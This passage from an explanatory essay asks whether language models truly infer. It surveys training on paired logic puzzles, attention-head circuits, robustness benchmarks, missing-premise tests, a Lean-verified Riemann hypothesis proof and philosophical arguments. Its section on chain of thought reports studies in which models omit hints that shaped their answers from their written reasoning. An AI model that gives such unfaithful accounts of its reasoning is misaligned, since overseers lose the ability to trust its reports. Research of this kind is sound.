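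Vompa and Tammet's remedy was, in effect, to put the deletion test into the training data. Their program takes a puzzle whose answer is "yes" and removes rules or facts until the answer becomes "no", then adds others to keep the total numbers of each about the same. It also turns "no" into "yes" by adding a single rule that completes a proof. The two puzzles in each pair look almost the same but have opposite answers. On the rules-first puzzles, this reduced the correlation between the number of rules and the answer from 0.28 to 0.02.

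They also let the network see the whole puzzle at once, because transformers that read only from left to right tend to do badly when the premises are not in proof order. They trained it both to answer directly and to write out the steps of forward chaining. In eight-layer networks trained on rules-first puzzles and tested on answers-first ones, this joint training raised the accuracy of direct answers by about 19 percentage points on average. Adding the paired puzzles to the joint training raised it by about 7 more.

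With enough layers, direct answers became almost as accurate as answers with written steps, but the networks still needed the written steps on puzzles requiring more rounds than any in training. Vompa and Tammet counted failures of soundness (deriving something that does not follow) and completeness (missing something that does). Training had brought the networks much closer to forward chaining than BERT was in 2022, but a high score on test puzzles does not prove that a network will solve other puzzles correctly.

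### Circuits for a single rule

These small networks had trained only on puzzles. *A Implies B* (2024), by researchers at Purdue University and Google, examines three language models trained on ordinary text: Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B. One of its problems has the rules "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", and the facts that A is true, B is false and D is true. The question is whether C is true. A model has to find the first rule, ignore the second and pick out the fact that A is true.

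The researchers ran a model on this problem, then ran it again with the question changed to E. Next, they repeated the first run but replaced the output of one of the model's attention heads with that head's output from the second run. If this pushed the model towards the answer about E, the head was part of the route from the question to the answer.

Thirteen attention heads in Gemma-2-9B were enough to produce 94 per cent of the model's normal preference for the right first word over the wrong one. They fall into four groups. One group finds the rule, another passes it on, a third looks up the relevant facts and the fourth chooses which fact to cite. When any one group was left out, the other three no longer produced the preference. The other two models have similar groups, and Gemma-2-27B also has heads that respond to the words "and" and "or".

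Most of this activity starts only after the question appears, so it resembles backward chaining more than forward chaining. Because the letters mean nothing, the heads must be responding to the arrangement of the sentences, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require for the basic kind of inference. This is good evidence that the answers, at least the correct ones, depend on the premises in the right way. But the models were correct only 70 to 86 per cent of the time, and they are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Each problem also needs only one rule, and the researchers leave longer chains for later work.

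Much smaller networks, with three layers, trained on the same problem were almost always right, but they mixed the steps together instead of carrying them out in separate parts. Two networks can therefore reach the same answers in different ways, and testing only their answers may not tell them apart.

### Varied and incomplete problems

Renaming the symbols makes no difference to the forward-chaining program, but a language model may answer one version of a problem correctly and another wrongly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this with 544 questions in groups of four closely related versions. They wanted questions that people find easy, and built each group from a question that at least one of five models had answered wrongly.

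The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try, and 100 per cent of the question groups when any of several tries could count. These five averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all versions of a question. One of the 18 models scored 80 percentage points lower on the strict measure than on the lenient one. These models could solve the problems, but not reliably. Most of the errors are weak evidence about logical ability, because 73 per cent of them involved visual perception, such as counting the mugs in a photograph that have no steam rising from them.

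Deleting a premise is a more direct test of deduction. *RealFin (2026)* removes a necessary premise from finance questions so that none of the offered answers follows. Models often choose one anyway, as though they had replaced the missing premise with a default assumption. If that assumption matches the deleted premise, ordinary scoring counts the answer as correct.

*Ask, Condition or Abstain (2026)* distinguishes several ways a model may respond to a missing premise: silently making up the information, stating an assumption, declining to answer, giving a conditional answer, or asking for what is missing. Suppose someone deletes up_s3 and asks whether l2 is lit. A model that answers "yes" fails the test, but one that answers "yes, if s3 is up" passes, because the remaining clauses entail that conditional. The forward-chaining program could only answer "no", since it never derives rules.

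Models may also use premises that appear only in the question. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, took school arithmetic problems and added information to the question that the problem did not support. In one, Jones has 14 items to sell but the problem gives no price. When the question mentioned that Jones was born in Ohio, the model replied that it could not work out the total in dollars. When the question mentioned a price of $3 each, it answered $42. Across four open models with up to 26 billion weights, the models were 8 to 30 percentage points less likely to reply that the problem lacked information when the added premise was usable than when it was not.

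Madiraju notes that accepting a premise from the person asking can be legitimate conditional reasoning. The wiring program likewise accepts every fact on its list, true or not. The answer of $42 therefore shows that the model used the premise, which satisfies the dependence requirement. The model's mistake, if it made one, was not checking where the premise came from.

### What the written steps leave out

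Many language models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps may have had no effect on the answer, and they may omit something that affected it, even though they look like a record of the reasoning.

*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training? (2026)* defines two extremes for the first possibility. In stepwise reasoning, the answer depends only on the written step, while in skip-step reasoning it depends only on the original problem. For example, a model solving (3 + 4) × 2 might write "7 × 2" as its first step. If someone changes the 7 to an 8 before the model continues, a stepwise model answers 16, while a skip-step model still gives the correct answer, 14, because it does not use the written step.

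Trained models rely partly on their written reasoning. Madiraju tested one small model by removing or changing a number late in its written work. The model still reached the right answer 98 per cent of the time when the number was missing, but only 35 per cent of the time when it was wrong, so the written numbers clearly influenced what came next. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations (2026)* measures how often five open models needed their written reasoning. Among the problems on which they finished writing, they needed it 84 to 92 per cent of the time on one set of mathematics problems and 72 to 83 per cent on another.

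To study what models leave out of their written reasoning, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours one of the options. If a model changes its answer to match the hint, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written steps mention it. *Lie to Me (2026)* cites an earlier result by Chen and colleagues, in which the model DeepSeek R1 acknowledged the hint 39 per cent of the time. In the paper's own tests, the rate varied widely between model families, but all the models acknowledged hints that involved breaking a rule more often than hints that applied social pressure. Models also mentioned hints more often in their preliminary reasoning than in their answers to the user.

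It matters when a model leaves out what influenced its answer, because the argument it writes can be valid even though something else produced the conclusion. A person in the belief-bias experiments might similarly choose an answer because it is believable and then defend it with a good argument. Readers can check from the text whether the model's argument is valid, but they have to change the inputs to find out what the answer depended on.

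### Lean and the Riemann hypothesis

A proof's validity does not depend on how it was found, so a separate program can check a proof from an unreliable source. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had found with the company's language model, Claude. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein 2026) reports that the proof consisted of 175,187 files, with about 17 million lines in the language Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released only the code.

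The next day, Lean's users certified the proof. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons for their confidence:

1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted it for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people found independently.
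3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two separate tools compared them.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accept every step.

A checker's central program, its kernel, accepts a step only if one of a fixed set of rules allows it. Like the wiring program, the kernel is deterministic. Rubinstein ran an independently written kernel, which checked 1,484,729 definitions and theorems and found no errors. In a separate check, recorded in Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the same kernel took less than half an hour on the full proof. Formal proofs, relative to set theory, show that two of the checkers cannot accept a false proof. These proofs have the same purpose as the soundness proof for forward chaining.

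Claude found a proof that the kernel could accept. At any point in a proof, the rules permit endless valid steps, and almost none of them help complete it. A kernel can check whether a step is allowed but cannot find a useful one. Claude could suggest steps, and Alpöge guided it over months of work. The certification did not require Claude to reason soundly, so the proof would still be valid if Claude had reached the same file through shortcuts or lucky guesses.

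A kernel is also much stricter than a language model acting as a judge. If someone deletes a theorem that later steps use, Lean rejects the file. Madiraju gave language models worked solutions with a required step deleted and asked whether the answer followed. The models approved 78 to 99 per cent of these solutions. Some of this leniency is defensible because a reader can often fill in a missing step, but the kernel does not accept a proof with a required step missing.

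No kernel could confirm that the symbols in the statement mean what number theorists intend, just as nothing in the wiring program showed whether it described a house or a bakery. The checks also did not show why the hypothesis is true, so for a while mathematicians knew that the conclusion followed without understanding how. Rubinstein began writing a guide for human readers with the help of language models. By 22 November the draft had 265 pages and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright.

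### Whether a language model infers

Some writers think that results like these, or even much more ordinary ones, are enough to show that language models infer. *Language and Thought (2025)* holds that models draw reasonable conclusions from descriptions of situations in a wide range of subjects, and that little more argument is needed. Even if a model answered by reproducing text from its training data, choosing which text to reproduce would itself require difficult inference.

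The opposing view is that a model only predicts words. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing? (2025)* describes this prediction as purely statistical inference, whose results resemble reasoning because the training text contains so much human reasoning. It argues that people who see smoke infer a real fire, whereas a model predicts the word "fire" in a sentence. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason (2025)* concludes that standard definitions of reasoning do not fit what transformers compute.

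The point about smoke is a form of the objection about meaning, and it has some force against a model with no contact with fires. But calling a model "statistical" does not settle whether it follows rules of logic, just as calling Haldane's brain "chemical" did not settle whether it did. Zhang and colleagues' BERT answered from statistical clues and failed when those clues changed. Training on paired puzzles, which is also statistical, produced networks that relied on such clues much less. Researchers can edit the premises to test whether a particular network's answers depend on what the premises imply.

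Stoljar and Zhang offered a different argument in 2024, which Gottlieb and colleagues set out as follows:

1. If language models think, they are rational.
2. If language models think, they are not rational.
3. Therefore, language models do not think.

Stoljar and Zhang argued that models are not rational because a model's premises would be about patterns of words, which give no support to conclusions about the world. Gottlieb and colleagues argue that a thinking model would not have to be rational, because a teacher can mark a pupil's inference as incorrect without denying that the pupil made one. They show that several theories of inference count incorrect inferences as inferences, including Boghossian's, which requires a thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion. A thinker can take bad premises to support a conclusion, so a model that always inferred badly would still be thinking.

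They nevertheless doubt that models infer. They argue that models, if they think at all, only associate one thought with another, as people associate Paris with France. They distinguish association from inference by what can change the link between two thoughts. Reasons do not break an association, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum noted, but repeatedly meeting one thing without the other can, and so can attaching an opposite reward or penalty.

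Gottlieb and colleagues think that training changes a model in just these ways. A model that has read only the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" always continues "sleep" with "furiously". Further training on ordinary text weakens this link, because "sleep" usually appears there without "furiously". When people rate a model's replies and training makes the low-rated ones rarer, low ratings work like penalties. Changing the temperature alters the output without acting on any particular link.

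Conversation is the difficult case because a model often changes its answer when a user gives it a reason. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that a consideration can be a thinker's own reason only if the thinker believes it. They hold that a model's beliefs, if it has any, are in its weights, which stay fixed during a conversation. On this view, a model cannot come to believe what a user tells it, so what the user says cannot be the model's own reason for changing its answer.

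This argument depends heavily on where beliefs must be stored. The forward-chaining program's instructions also stay fixed, yet adding up_s3 to its list of facts changes what it derives. The text of a conversation, and the calculations a model makes from it, could serve as such a list. Gottlieb and colleagues count both passing judgements and settled beliefs as thoughts, and Anna's thought that today is Monday need not last long to be part of an inference. The circuits in *A Implies B* also operate while the weights are fixed. They locate the rule relevant to the question and then the facts needed to apply it, which is hard to describe as an association between two thoughts.

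Other evidence supports Gottlieb and colleagues, including studies that suggest transformers do not handle variables as a formal rule would. They also discuss the philosopher Cameron Buckner's view that the simplest inferences are a refined kind of association. His example is a group of lions that have learned to attack giraffes only in sandy riverbeds, where the giraffes get stuck and cannot kick. If Buckner is right, evidence that language models associate would not show that they fail to infer.

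*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing (2026)* raises a doubt closer to Boghossian's taking condition. A model may produce several explanations and select the most frequent or most consistent one, but doing so does not amount to recognising any of them as a reason or endorsing one as its own conclusion. Frequency is a poor substitute for support. A model that submitted its proofs to Lean and discarded those that failed would instead select by validity, and its conclusions could be corrected in the way Broome thinks reasoning requires. But Lean would do the checking, and a defender of the taking condition could still ask whether the model itself took its conclusions to follow from its premises.
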